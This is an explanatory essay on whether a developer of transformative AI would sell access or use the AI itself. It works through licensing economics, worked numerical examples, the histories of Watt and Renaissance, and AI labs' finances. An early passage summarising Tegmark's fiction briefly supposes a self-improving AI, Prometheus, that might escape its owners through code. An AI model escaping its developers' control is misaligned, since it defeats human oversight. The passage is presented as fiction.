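# Would a developer of transformative AI sell it? Patents, licences, withheld models and other economic signals

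## What is the argument that a developer of transformative AI would not sell it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and charge the public and other businesses to use them. Some of their executives also predict that AI will soon do much of the economy's work. Many onlookers argue that this business is inconsistent with the prediction, because the owner of a system that could invent drugs, write profitable software and beat the stock market would use it to do those things rather than rent it out for a monthly fee. If they are right, outsiders can judge how capable a company's AI is from what the company sells, patents, withholds and earns.

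The argument has no known author and circulates mostly in online discussion. A typical version appeared in April 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Someone had asked what use an AI would be if its maker couldn't sell access without buyers using it to build a rival. A commenter called dragonwriter replied that "you just don't sell access", and that the owner would instead enter other industries directly, starting where a small investment brings the highest return and reinvesting the proceeds in one industry after another.

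An early version of the argument by a named author is fictional. *The Last Invention of Man*, which Nautilus excerpted from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), follows the Omega Team, a secretive group inside an AI company whose system, Prometheus, has learned to improve itself. The Omegas never offer Prometheus to customers. They first use it to do paid work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and double their money every eight hours until they make about $1 million a day, the most they can make there without attracting notice. They consider the stock market but decide that products would make more money. They rule out computer games because Prometheus might escape through the code, and instead make animated series, which bring in over $100 million a day after three months. Companies they secretly control then release batteries, solar panels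 and drugs. The Omegas file the patents through proxies and keep their best computer hardware for Prometheus.

In Tegmark's story, the rest of the Omegas' company makes its money from ordinary commercial AI, and the sensational patents are in other firms' names. An outside observer looking for such a system would have seen nothing unusual if they had checked only what the company sold and patented.

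Economists usually apply a more general form of this argument to themselves. In *Voodoo Economics*, Deirdre McCloskey considers an expert who claims to know next month's price of corn. If he knew better than the market, he could make $500 by trading on his forecast, then borrow to make $500,000 and eventually $500 million. Since he is not rich, he must not know better than the market. McCloskey calls "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" the American Question, and also asks it of an investment adviser who sells tips when she could trade on them.

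McCloskey's *The Art of Forecasting* points out that Data Resources, a forecasting firm with revenues of $84 million in 1984, did not speculate on its own forecasts of prices and interest rates. That is decent evidence that the forecasts could not beat the market, but not that they were worthless, since customers paid $84 million for the firm's services. McCloskey also limits the argument to profitable forecasts. A good forecast of quantities normally earns the forecaster nothing, so someone can be very good at those and stay poor. The same limit applies to AI, because a system might do excellent work that its owner has no way to profit from.

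### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its design. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal take a similar standard from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who also required the change to come much faster than in earlier revolutions. They don't expect a threshold on any single economic measure to mark its arrival.

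Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ, and some are written into contracts between companies. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it as a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Companies have used the term more loosely. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI and others began using it in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and it later became central to their marketing.

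Unlike AGI, which describes a system, transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy. Nobody could hide a transformed economy or would need to study a company's patents to detect one, so the argument has to be about a system that could transform the economy but has not yet done so. Such a system must also do more than invent. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative when it lets machines replace labour closely enough for capital to drive growth without workers. In their models, automating production is enough to speed up growth dramatically, while automating research alone may speed it up or may leave it bounded. An AI that is brilliant at inventing could therefore fall short of being transformative, so a run of inventions would be evidence only of an AI that can invent.

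Selling access means charging customers to use a model, by subscription or through a programming interface (API), while the developer keeps the model. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model to do research, trade, invent or make products. A patent is a right, granted by a government for a limited time, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the inventor must publish how it works. Licensing means letting others use an invention for a fee or a share of revenue. A trade secret is valuable knowledge that its owner protects by hiding it. It has no fixed term, but it gives no protection against a rival who discovers the same thing independently.

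### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system can do most valuable work, including invention.
2. Its owner can turn that work into profit.
3. Using the system alone pays the owner more than selling access to it.
4. The owner acts on profit.

If all four premises hold, the owner does not sell. People who make the argument tend to defend premise 1 and treat the other three as obvious, although they are not.

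AI companies have encouraged premise 2. The AI Now Institute (2024) reports that OpenAI and others described a technology so powerful that "you could simply ask it how to make more money". The debate about rich economists suggests that knowing how to make money is not enough. Marginal Revolution's *If economists are so smart, why aren’t they rich?* (2022) lists three main ways to beat the market's return: build and sell a new product, assemble and keep a talented team of quantitative traders, or see something that other investors have missed. Even the last requires starting capital. Under dragonwriter's comment, another user made the same objection about AI, arguing that Google launches products badly despite its enormous resources because a successful product also requires things like a feel for what customers need. Economists call these other requirements complementary assets.

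The objection reduces premise 2 to a weaker claim, that the owner can profit quickly in some fields and slowly in others. McCloskey's reply to the economist who pleads lack of capital is that investors would gladly back a forecaster who could really forecast. Lack of capital is an even weaker excuse for a large AI company than for a professor. Premise 1, taken at full strength, also covers some of the other missing inputs, since a system that can do most valuable work can presumably do market research. But the owner would still have to build factories and wait for clinical trials to finish.

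Whether the argument succeeds seems to depend mainly on premise 3.

The argument compares the profit from using a system with the profit from selling it, and a system that earns its owner a great deal can still earn more through sales. It also assumes that the owner has to choose. A company could do both unless selling got in the way, either by turning customers into competitors or by drawing on the same staff, computers and management attention. The system that dragonwriter imagines has no match, but a reply in the thread pointed out that a company that stopped selling would hand its subscribers to rivals, who could spend the extra income on catching up. Profit also shrinks as more firms hold the same advantage, which economists call rent dissipation.

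Premise 4 is about motives. Peter Coy's first explanation in *If Economists Are So Smart, Why Ain't They Rich?* is that economists are not trying to be rich, since many choose to work for governments and universities. OpenAI has made a comparable claim about itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that it had capped its shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to capture value without bound. Elsewhere it presents broad access, including a free version of its chatbot, as part of its mission, and in *Our approach to patents* (2025) it pledged to use its patents only defensively. These statements deserve less weight because they are a company's account of its own motives, and because OpenAI later announced a move from capped returns to ordinary stock. But premise 4 fails if a developer is even partly sincere about such aims, since such a developer might sell a transformative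 system for much less than it could earn by using it alone.

### Two inferences

People use the argument to conclude either that a company has no transformative AI because it sells access, or that a company has transformative AI because it has stopped selling access.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a version of this argument in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* in October 2025, just after OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. Newport argued that a company which still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy would not chase advertising money with videos of historical figures wrestling, or consider offering erotica to adults. He concluded that OpenAI's technology was impressive but not powerful enough to remake the world all at once. Reece (2025), who quoted the passage that month, called the app a gimmick.

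Newport's evidence is most directly about what OpenAI's managers believed. It is less direct evidence of what the technology can do, because managers can underrate or overrate their own system.

If the four premises are true, owners of transformative AI do not sell it, so any model a company sells is not transformative. The company may still be keeping a better one. The premises do not show that a company that stops selling a model has transformative AI, because companies without it may stop too. They may withdraw a model that costs too much to run or that they fear will be misused. Labs could also change how they make money without having transformative AI. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* gives crowding among rivals as a reason why labs might sell products instead of models, and Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*,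 expects labs to earn money by starting their own companies.

Even if only companies with transformative AI ever stopped selling, a sale would not prove that the seller lacked it. Stopping would prove that a company had transformative AI, but some companies that had it might carry on selling.

### How strong is a signal?

Few signals are conclusive, so it helps to measure how much each one should change an opinion. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the signal if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

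Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a certain company has transformative AI, and a signal would appear in 60% of worlds where it does and 30% of worlds where it does not, a ratio of 2. Out of 1,000 such worlds, the company has transformative AI in 100, and the signal appears in 60 of those. The signal also appears in 270 of the other 900. The company therefore has transformative AI in 60 of the 330 worlds with the signal, so seeing the signal raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. If the signal does not appear, the probability falls to about 6%, because the company has transformative AI in 40 of the remaining 670 worlds.

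The same arithmetic shows why the conclusions from selling and from stopping need separate support. Both rows of this table start from a 10% chance of transformative AI, and the sales percentages are invented.

| Companies with transformative AI that sell | Companies without it that sell | Chance of transformative AI, given a sale | Chance of transformative AI, given no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 17% |
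| 50% | 98% | 5% | 74% |

In the top line, owners of transformative AI almost never sell, so a sale nearly rules out that a company has it. The absence of a sale is only weak evidence that it does, because half of the other companies don't sell either. In the bottom line, almost every ordinary company sells, so a refusal to sell is strong evidence that a company has transformative AI, while a sale lowers the chance only from 10% to 5%.

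A signal is weaker evidence of transformative AI when it often has other causes. Suppose that having transformative AI would by itself lead a company to withhold its best model half the time, and that unrelated reasons, such as cost, lead companies to withhold with probability *b*. If these causes work independently, the likelihood ratio is 1 + 0.5(1 − *b*)/*b*. When *b* is 5%, the ratio is 10.5, and withholding raises a 10% chance that the company has transformative AI to 54%. At 30%, the ratio is about 2.2 and the chance rises only to 19%. At 60%, the ratio is 1.3 and the chance rises to 13%. The ratio falls because unrelated reasons become more common, while the effect of transformative AI on withholding is assumed to stay the same.

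A company may sell products for reasons other than lacking transformative AI. *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?*, a forum post about OpenAI's video app and web browser, suggests that investors may want revenue or more products, that the products may collect training data, and that OpenAI may want projects on which to try out its own coding assistant. A company with a very powerful system could have any of these reasons, and each would make a sale more likely, whereas Newport's argument requires that such a company would rarely sell. How much more likely is a matter of judgement, since there is no agreed case of a company with transformative AI.

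## When does an inventor earn more by using an invention than by selling it?

Premise 3 is that the owner of a transformative system earns more by keeping it for its own use than by selling access to it. Economists have studied the same choice for older inventions, from chemical processes to steam engines. In their account, which option earns more depends mostly on how easily buyers can copy the invention and what else the owner needs to earn money from it.

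### Why information is hard to sell

The classic reason for keeping an invention comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow treated an invention as information, which costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. Unless the law prevents it, the first buyer can copy and resell the information, which ends the inventor's monopoly. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the original owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information themselves. He added that this might not be worth much, because the owner "may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others".

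Information is also hard to sell because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they have no reason to pay. A patent solves this by making it safe for the inventor to disclose the idea. Arora and Ceccagnoli (2006), in *Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms’ Incentives for Technology Licensing*, also describe theoretical ways to license a secret without a patent. For example, an inventor could show the secret to one firm and threaten to reveal more of it to competitors if the firm breaks the deal. They caution that nobody knew how much such arrangements mattered in practice.

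An AI company that sells access avoids much of this problem because it gives customers the model's answers but keeps the model. Customers can test the model on their own work without learning how to build one. A rival can still collect the answers and train a cheaper model on them, which is called distillation. Arrow's problem applies more directly to what a model discovers. If a model finds a profitable trading rule, the rule is ordinary information, and its owner has the usual reasons to keep it secret.

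Arrow also worked out what an inventor could earn if royalties were fully enforceable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many competing firms make a product for $60 a unit and sell it at $60. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy (100 − *p*) million units a year. An inventor finds a way to make the product for $40 a unit. Firms can go back to the old method, so they will pay a royalty of at most $20 a unit. At that royalty the price stays at $60, the firms sell 40 million units, and the inventor collects $800 million a year.

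The inventor could build factories and make the product instead. But it couldn't charge more than $60, because firms using the old method would undercut it, so it would also earn $800 million. The two strategies also earn the same for a bigger invention. If the new cost is $10, a monopolist's most profitable price is $55, which is below the old cost. At that price, the inventor would sell 45 million units at a profit of $45 each, or about $2 billion. It would earn the same amount by licensing the invention for a royalty of $45 per unit.

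An inventor who can enforce royalties earns no more by using an invention than by licensing it to equally good producers. If using it earns more, the inventor must be either unable to collect the full royalty or better at running the business than the licensees. People who argue that a developer would keep transformative AI usually have the second reason in mind, since they assume the AI would outperform existing companies at their own work.

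### Complementary assets

EMI, a British music and electronics company, tried to build a business on its own invention, the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. It introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead in the market, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer who developed the scanner, shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries.

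The economist David Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, attributes the failure to what EMI lacked. The scanner was much more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed extensive training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and a smaller competitor, Technicare, already had that capability and a reputation for reliable medical equipment. They could also copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. New American controls on expensive hospital equipment also shrank the market from 1977. Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner such as Siemens.

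The missing training and servicing were complementary assets. Some complementary assets are generic, such as the equipment for making running shoes, which an inventor can hire from many suppliers. Others are specialised, meaning the invention depends on them or they depend on it. The owner of a specialised asset can demand a large part of the profit. Teece says that if anyone can copy the invention and established firms control an asset it needs, those firms could take all the profit.

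According to Teece, licensing works best when the invention is hard to copy and the complementary assets are generic. His main example is petrochemicals. Many chemical processes depend on a catalyst whose important properties a licensee can't reproduce by analysing it, so the licensee has to keep getting it from the inventor, who can cut off the supply if the licensee breaks the contract. Selling an AI model through an API is similar, because the customer builds a business around something that it can't copy and that the developer can switch off.

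When an invention is easy to copy and needs specialised assets, Teece recommends owning the most important ones, provided the inventor has the money and time. He doubts that many inventors can own them all, since even a personal computer combines so many technologies that no single company can keep up with every one. But he also mentions that an inventor can buy assets the invention will make more valuable before announcing it, which supports the case for keeping transformative AI secret. A developer could buy shares in companies whose laboratories or power stations its system would need, and profit without running any of them.

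*The Product Market and the Market for Ideas* (Gans and Stern, 2003) applies this reasoning to start-ups. *Commercialization strategies for start-ups* (Belleflamme, 2012) summarises its starting point, which is that young, small firms know their markets imperfectly, so their main problem is commercialising inventions rather than making them. An established firm with the right complementary assets is the obvious partner, but it may also be the firm best able to exploit the idea without paying. A start-up should therefore cooperate if it can protect its idea and needs the established firm's assets. If either condition fails, it has more reason to compete.

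*When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, by Gans, Hsu and Stern, studied over 100 start-ups. Those start-ups were more likely to cooperate with established firms if they controlled their intellectual property, had venture capital backing, which makes bargaining easier, or needed specialised assets that were relatively expensive to control. The paper concludes that competition from start-ups often reflects a failure in the market for ideas. An inventor's decision to use an invention rather than sell it therefore doesn't necessarily show that the invention is exceptional, since some of these start-ups entered the market because they couldn't safely sell.

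### What selling costs the seller

Licensing is profitable for an inventor only when the income from it exceeds the profit the inventor loses to competition from the licensee. In *Licensing the market for technology*, Arora and Fosfuri (2003) call this income the revenue effect and the lost profit rent dissipation.

By this rule, a firm with a unique technology should often refuse to license it to competitors. But established firms in technology-based industries often license to potential competitors. Arora and Fosfuri explain this by allowing that more than one firm may have a suitable technology.

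Suppose a new competitor would pay $10 million for a licence and would cost the existing producers $12 million in total profit. A firm with the only technology and the whole market would lose $2 million by licensing, so it refuses. If two firms have equally good technologies and share the market equally, each loses only $6 million when a competitor enters. The firm that grants the licence therefore gains $4 million, while the other loses $6 million. The other firm can then gain $4 million by licensing to a second competitor, because the $10 million fee exceeds its additional $6 million loss. Both firms license, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if neither had. These figures are invented, but Arora and Fosfuri find the same pattern, in which licensing pays each firm although their joint profits may be higher without it.

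They also predict that firms grant fewer licences when their products are more distinctive, because a licensee that closely copies a distinctive product takes most of its customers from the licensor. When all the products in a market are alike, the licensee takes customers from every firm, so the licensor bears only part of the loss. Fosfuri (2006) applied the same trade-off to large firms that could exploit their technology themselves.

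Some evidence suggests that the losses are real. *I never promised you a rose garden* found that licensing valuable technology was associated with slower growth in the licensor's market share, and that licensors asked for stronger payment terms to compensate. The licences may not have caused the slowdown, since firms that already expect to lose market share may be more willing to license.

A developer with close rivals therefore has a reason to sell even to its own competitors, because if it refuses, a rival may supply them. That reason disappears when only one company has transformative AI, so the argument for keeping it is strongest then. But rent dissipation only explains why that company would refuse to sell to firms that compete with it, not why it would refuse to sell to everyone else.

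### Technologies with many uses

A technology with many uses has many potential buyers who don't compete with its owner. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995) is the standard account of such technologies. It describes them as spreading across many sectors, continuing to improve, and making invention in those sectors more worthwhile. Much of a general-purpose technology's value therefore depends on what its users invent. The maker of a better computer chip gains when other firms design products around it, which they can do only if they can buy it.

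In *General Technologies, Product Market Fragmentation, and the Market for Technology* (2013), Alfonso Gambardella and Marco Giarratana argued that licensing a general technology is most attractive when product markets are fragmented. The owner then serves only a few of the markets where the technology is useful, and can license it in distant ones without creating competitors.

The market for language models seems to be fragmented in this way. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, looked at the technical categories assigned to American patent applications from 2019 to 2023 that involved generating natural language. IBM had the most applications, yet they covered only a quarter of the categories found across the whole set. Google's covered 13% and Microsoft's 12%. These figures suggest that most uses of a language model lie outside the business of even the largest technology firms. However,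 patent categories are only a rough guide to where a company could compete, and a company with transformative AI might be able to move into new fields much faster than IBM can.

### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers shows why the number of markets matters. Suppose an AI system is worth $10 billion a year to each of 100 industries. If its developer sells access to all of them and captures 10% of that value, it earns $1 billion a year per industry, or $100 billion in total. If it instead competes in one industry using the system itself, it captures 60% of the value there but has to spend $2 billion a year on factories, staff and other business needs, which leaves a profit of $4 billion a year.

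In any one industry, then, the developer earns four times as much by using the system as by selling it. This is why the argument sounds convincing when the example is a single drug or a single trading strategy. But if the developer can manage only five new businesses at once, it earns $20 billion by using the system and $100 billion by selling it. It would have to enter more than 25 industries to earn more by keeping the system to itself.

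Even if the developer captured all the value in five industries and had no costs, it would earn $50 billion, half of what it could earn from selling. To earn more than that, it would have to enter many industries, each of which needs its own customers, equipment, permits and managers. So the argument holds only if the AI can replace complementary assets as well as inventors. If the AI did excellent research but left its owner to assemble everything else, the owner would earn more by selling it.

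The comparison depends heavily on the seller's 10% share. An inventor that enters five industries would earn more by using the model than by selling it if the seller's share fell below 2%, which could happen if many companies sold similar models and competed on price. But those companies could also enter the same industries, or sell to firms already there, which would reduce the profits from own use.

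The example so far assumes that the developer must sell either to everyone or to no one. If it can instead keep five industries for itself and sell to the other 95, it earns $20 billion from the five and $95 billion from the rest. The total of $115 billion is more than it would earn by selling to all 100 industries, or by using the invention in the five and selling to no one. If it keeps *k* industries, it earns 100 + 3*k* billion dollars, so it earns the most by entering every industry it can and selling to all the others. The threshold of 25 industries no longer applies, and the developer would have no reason to stop selling until it had entered all 100.

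That result assumes that selling doesn't harm the developer's own businesses. Suppose selling creates competitors who reduce the developer's profit from own use by a fraction *d*. Sales to the other industries then bring in 100 − *k* billion dollars and cost the developer 4*kd* billion. The developer earns more by stopping all sales only if *d* is greater than (100 − *k*)/(4*k*).

| Industries the developer can enter | Profit from own use alone | Profit from keeping these and selling to the rest, if selling does no harm | Share of own-use profit that selling must destroy before stopping pays |
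|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20bn | $115bn | Stopping never pays |
| 25 | $100bn | $175bn | More than 75% |
| 50 | $200bn | $250bn | More than 25% |
| 80 | $320bn | $340bn | More than about 6% |

A developer that could enter fewer than 20 industries should keep selling even if its sales wiped out the profits of its own businesses, while one that could enter 80 might stop even if sales did those profits fairly minor damage. On these numbers, a company whose AI was getting better at replacing complementary assets would take over particular industries long before it stopped selling altogether. An early sign would be that it refused to sell to customers in the industries it had entered but still sold to everyone else.

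The example also assumes that the developer has enough computing power to serve customers and run its own businesses. If it doesn't, it will use its computers where each one earns the most, which could mean dropping customers while it still has few businesses of its own.

### Two models of AI developers

Habibi also built a mathematical model of a developer that both uses its AI and supplies it to others. The developer owns a language model of quality *q* and a fraction *m* of all the software applications that could use one. In each period, it can supply the other applications by keeping the model closed and selling access through an API, or by releasing the model openly for anyone to use for free. It can't take back an open release. Either way, it keeps using the model in its own applications.

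Opening the model costs the developer its API income but makes the model improve faster. In Habibi's economic model, the computing power that firms spend on applying an AI model also improves it. If the developer spends *K* in its own applications and everyone else spends *K*′, the quality of an open model in the next period is *q* + ψ*K* + φ*K*′, where ψ and φ measure how much each contribution helps. A closed model improves only to *q* + ψ*K*, and firms that don't buy access use a free rival model and improve that instead.

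How the developer weighs faster improvement against API income depends on *m*. A developer with few applications of its own gains little from a better model, so it keeps the model closed and collects API fees. A developer with a moderate share gains more from faster improvement than it loses in fees, so it is more willing to open the model. A developer that owns most of the applications already does most of the improving, so it gains little from outside help and has less reason to open the model. Willingness to open the model therefore rises and then falls with the developer's size. Habibi solved the economic model numerically and warns against taking the particular parameter values literally.

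A developer's lead over its rivals also affects whether it opens its model. Habibi shows that, for a given rival model, a developer opens its own model only if its quality is below a critical level. Habibi tested this on 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across many subjects. A lead of 10 points out of 100 over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers with a similar lead, which fits the prediction for companies with many applications of their own.

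These are correlations in a fairly small sample. The data also only distinguish models that are open from those that are not, so they can't show whether a bigger lead makes a developer less willing to sell. They support the weaker claim that developers give less away as they get further ahead.

In Habibi's theory, a developer that doesn't plan to open its model in the next period charges less than the price that would maximise its current income, because customers who can't afford the model would use the free rival and help that rival catch up. The theory therefore predicts that such a developer wouldn't refuse to sell by setting a price so high that nobody paid it, although it could. However, Habibi assumes that outside applications never take customers from the developer's own. This assumption rules out rent dissipation in product markets, the main reason a developer might have for withholding.

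*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), by Xu, Wang and colleagues, identifies a different drawback of own use. In their economic model, a developer charges a fee for its AI model, and a separate company, the deployer, adapts it into a product. Further adaptation becomes cheaper as the deployer gains experience with the AI model. In the second period, a rival developer appears, and the deployer can switch. Xu and colleagues then examine what changes if the first developer and the deployer merge and use only their own AI model.

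The merger removes the fee, so the merged company has more reason to invest in its product at the start. But the company also gives up the chance to switch to a rival model that might be cheaper to adapt. Merging raises the two companies' joint profit if experience with the first model is valuable enough, and can lower it otherwise.

Merging can reduce joint profit substantially. With the parameter values in Xu and colleagues' main illustration, and no benefit from experience, their formulas give a joint profit of about 43 for the separate companies and about 31 for the merged one. The merged company earns less even though it puts twice as much effort into adapting the model in the first period. It earns as much as the separate companies when the parameter for the value of experience reaches about 0.12, on a range from 0 to 0.27.

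This result matters most for developers with close rivals, because Xu and colleagues assume the competing AI models are similar in capability. A company with an unmatched system would lose little by using only that system. Their economic model also has one product, so it can't show whether the merged company would still sell to customers elsewhere.

### Boulton and Watt, and the Medallion fund

Steam power is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, and the owners of its most important patent let others use it. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and Watt went into partnership with the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton. Their engine used much less coal to pump water than the older Newcomen engine. It was especially attractive to the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which had to bring in coal by sea.

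The partners charged these mines a third of what the engine saved them on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. If the old engine would have burned £3,000 of coal in a year and the new one burned £1,200, the mine saved £1,800, of which it paid the partners £600 and kept £1,200. A counter on the engine recorded its strokes, so the partners could estimate how much work it had done. Boulton and Watt supplied the designs, some of the parts and an engineer to supervise construction, while the mine bought most of the rest from other manufacturers.

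This case fits the economics of licensing well. The patent protected the invention, and the mines already had the complementary assets, above all the ore. Boulton and Watt could sell to one mine after another without losing business of their own. They also followed a mixed strategy on a small scale by buying shares in some of the mines. Protecting the invention was hard, as Arrow would have expected. Many mine owners resented the payments, and the partners were still fighting infringers in court in 1799. After the patent expired, engineers began to share improvements to steam engines openly, a practice Habibi mentions as a forerunner of open-source software.

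The owners of Watt's steam engine sold it rather than keeping it for themselves, so anyone in 1780 who took selling as a sign of low value would have badly underestimated it. But a steam engine couldn't find ore or manage a mine, whereas under premise 1 transformative AI could do much of that work. The case is therefore good evidence that owners sell general technologies when they still need their customers' assets, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could replace the customers.

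Renaissance Technologies, the investment firm that the mathematician James Simons founded in 1982, kept its best invention. In 1988 it launched the Medallion fund to trade on patterns its researchers had found in market prices. It accepted money from outsiders at first, but closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by 2005, leaving a fund for employees and people connected with the firm. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts Medallion's average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% before fees and 39% after.

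A trading strategy meets nearly every condition that favours using an invention over selling it. Anyone who learns the strategy can copy it, and each additional user moves prices and reduces the others' profits, so rent dissipation is severe. The complementary assets are mostly generic, since a successful fund can rent computers and borrow money. Capacity is also limited. Renaissance kept its Medallion fund at around $10 billion by paying out profits, because a larger fund would have moved prices against itself. Once insiders had enough money to fill the fund, each dollar from an outsider would have displaced one of theirs.

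From 2005 Renaissance offered outsiders other funds, whose strategies could absorb much more money but earned much less. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the largest fund open to outsiders lost about a fifth, so the funds on offer were a poor guide to what the firm could do.

When Renaissance closed Medallion, outsiders could reasonably have concluded that it had an extremely profitable system, but not that the system was general. The system was worth keeping largely because it was only useful for trading, in markets where more users meant less profit for each. If the same software could also have designed engines or run hospitals, Renaissance could have sold it for those purposes without losing any trading profits, as long as it could stop the buyers from trading with it.

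## Why do AI companies sell access now, and what would make them stop?

Renaissance closed its best fund to outsiders, but the large AI developers sell most of their models to almost anyone who will pay. Their reasons are ordinary commercial ones that don't depend much on how close they think they are to transformative AI. They could also stop selling for ordinary reasons, such as copying by rivals or a shortage of computing power.

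### Why selling pays now

A developer that stopped selling today would quickly lose its customers to competitors. According to Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack*, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google perform similarly. Customers can also switch easily by using software that sends their requests to any of these companies.

Cheaper competitors are close behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Using a score that combines many tests of AI models, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

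The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some hosting companies run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large. Even so, four months is probably towards the low end. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can already do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

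Developers also need sales to pay for computing. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing power, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. About $70 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, compared with about $68 billion in annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay the first year's bills without selling anything. But nearly $450 billion is due by the end of 2030, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* notes that many of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

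Another reason to sell is that developers can learn from how people use their models, although this may matter less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapur describe a much-discussed cycle in which customers' data improves the model and the better model attracts more customers. They say it hasn't happened yet, because businesses are reluctant to let developers train on their data. Companies that build products on a developer's model can also learn from its users. Cursor, a coding tool that gives programmers access to several developers' models, can record which suggestions its users prefer and train its own models on those preferences. A developer that wants to learn from users therefore has more reason to sell its own coding tool than to supply Cursor.

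Finally, developers are too small to enter most of their customers' industries. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year. Anthropic had fewer than one employee for every two of those customers, so it couldn't have set up a competitor to more than a few of them. It also said that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Staff numbers may therefore limit developers less in software, though entering other industries would still take factories, permits and other complementary assets.

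### What a short lead is worth

A lead of a few months limits what a developer can charge for access, because customers can wait for a cheaper model or make do with one that already exists. It also limits how long the developer can profit from keeping its model secret.

Abramovitch, who expects AI labs to start their own companies, thinks a developer might charge 20% more for a slightly better model but not ten times more, since most tasks don't need the extra ability. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes coding agents as the first huge market where customers will keep paying a substantial premium for better models. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which also suggests that a small lead can be valuable. However, Chinese companies also differ in their prices, home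 market and access to computing power, so the lead can't explain the whole difference.

An example with invented numbers shows how a short lead limits secret use. Suppose a developer must choose between selling a new model and using it in its own business. Selling would bring in $1 billion a month until rivals catch up. The business would make $4 billion a month until then, but only after some months of preparation. With a four-month lead, selling earns $4 billion, so the business earns more only if it is ready in less than three months. That might be enough time to prepare a trading strategy, but not to build a factory. If preparation took two years, the lead would have to last more than 32 months for the business to earn more.

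The example assumes that the advantage becomes worthless once rivals catch up. This is roughly true of a trading strategy, but a patent or a loyal group of customers can stay valuable for years. A developer that keeps improving its models might also stay four months ahead indefinitely, so it would always have the best model for work like trading, where small differences in quality matter. But in a business that only needs a good enough model, rivals could enter four months after the developer did, even if its models had improved since.

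### Would a developer keep its best model for itself?

In July 2026, Big Technology argued that a developer's best strategy depends on its lead. If one or two companies are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several companies are evenly matched, they should sell products built on the models, because competition will remove most of the profit from the models themselves. A company with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't yet match.

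People who say that nobody would sell transformative AI usually expect the company furthest ahead to have the most reason to keep its model. Big Technology recommends the opposite, that a company far ahead sell access, which makes sense if it still needs its customers' complementary assets. Such a company could also sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest one. Big Technology recommends that a company with a narrow lead build products on a secret model, but those products might face equally good competitors within months. This approach works best for products that customers are reluctant to leave once they start using them.

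Big Technology also raises two objections to its own argument. The first is that developers would probably destroy their API revenue by keeping their best models to themselves, just as they prepare to go public. This is a serious problem for Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company was still revising its application to list on 17 November 2026. The pressure may last longer at OpenAI, which has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

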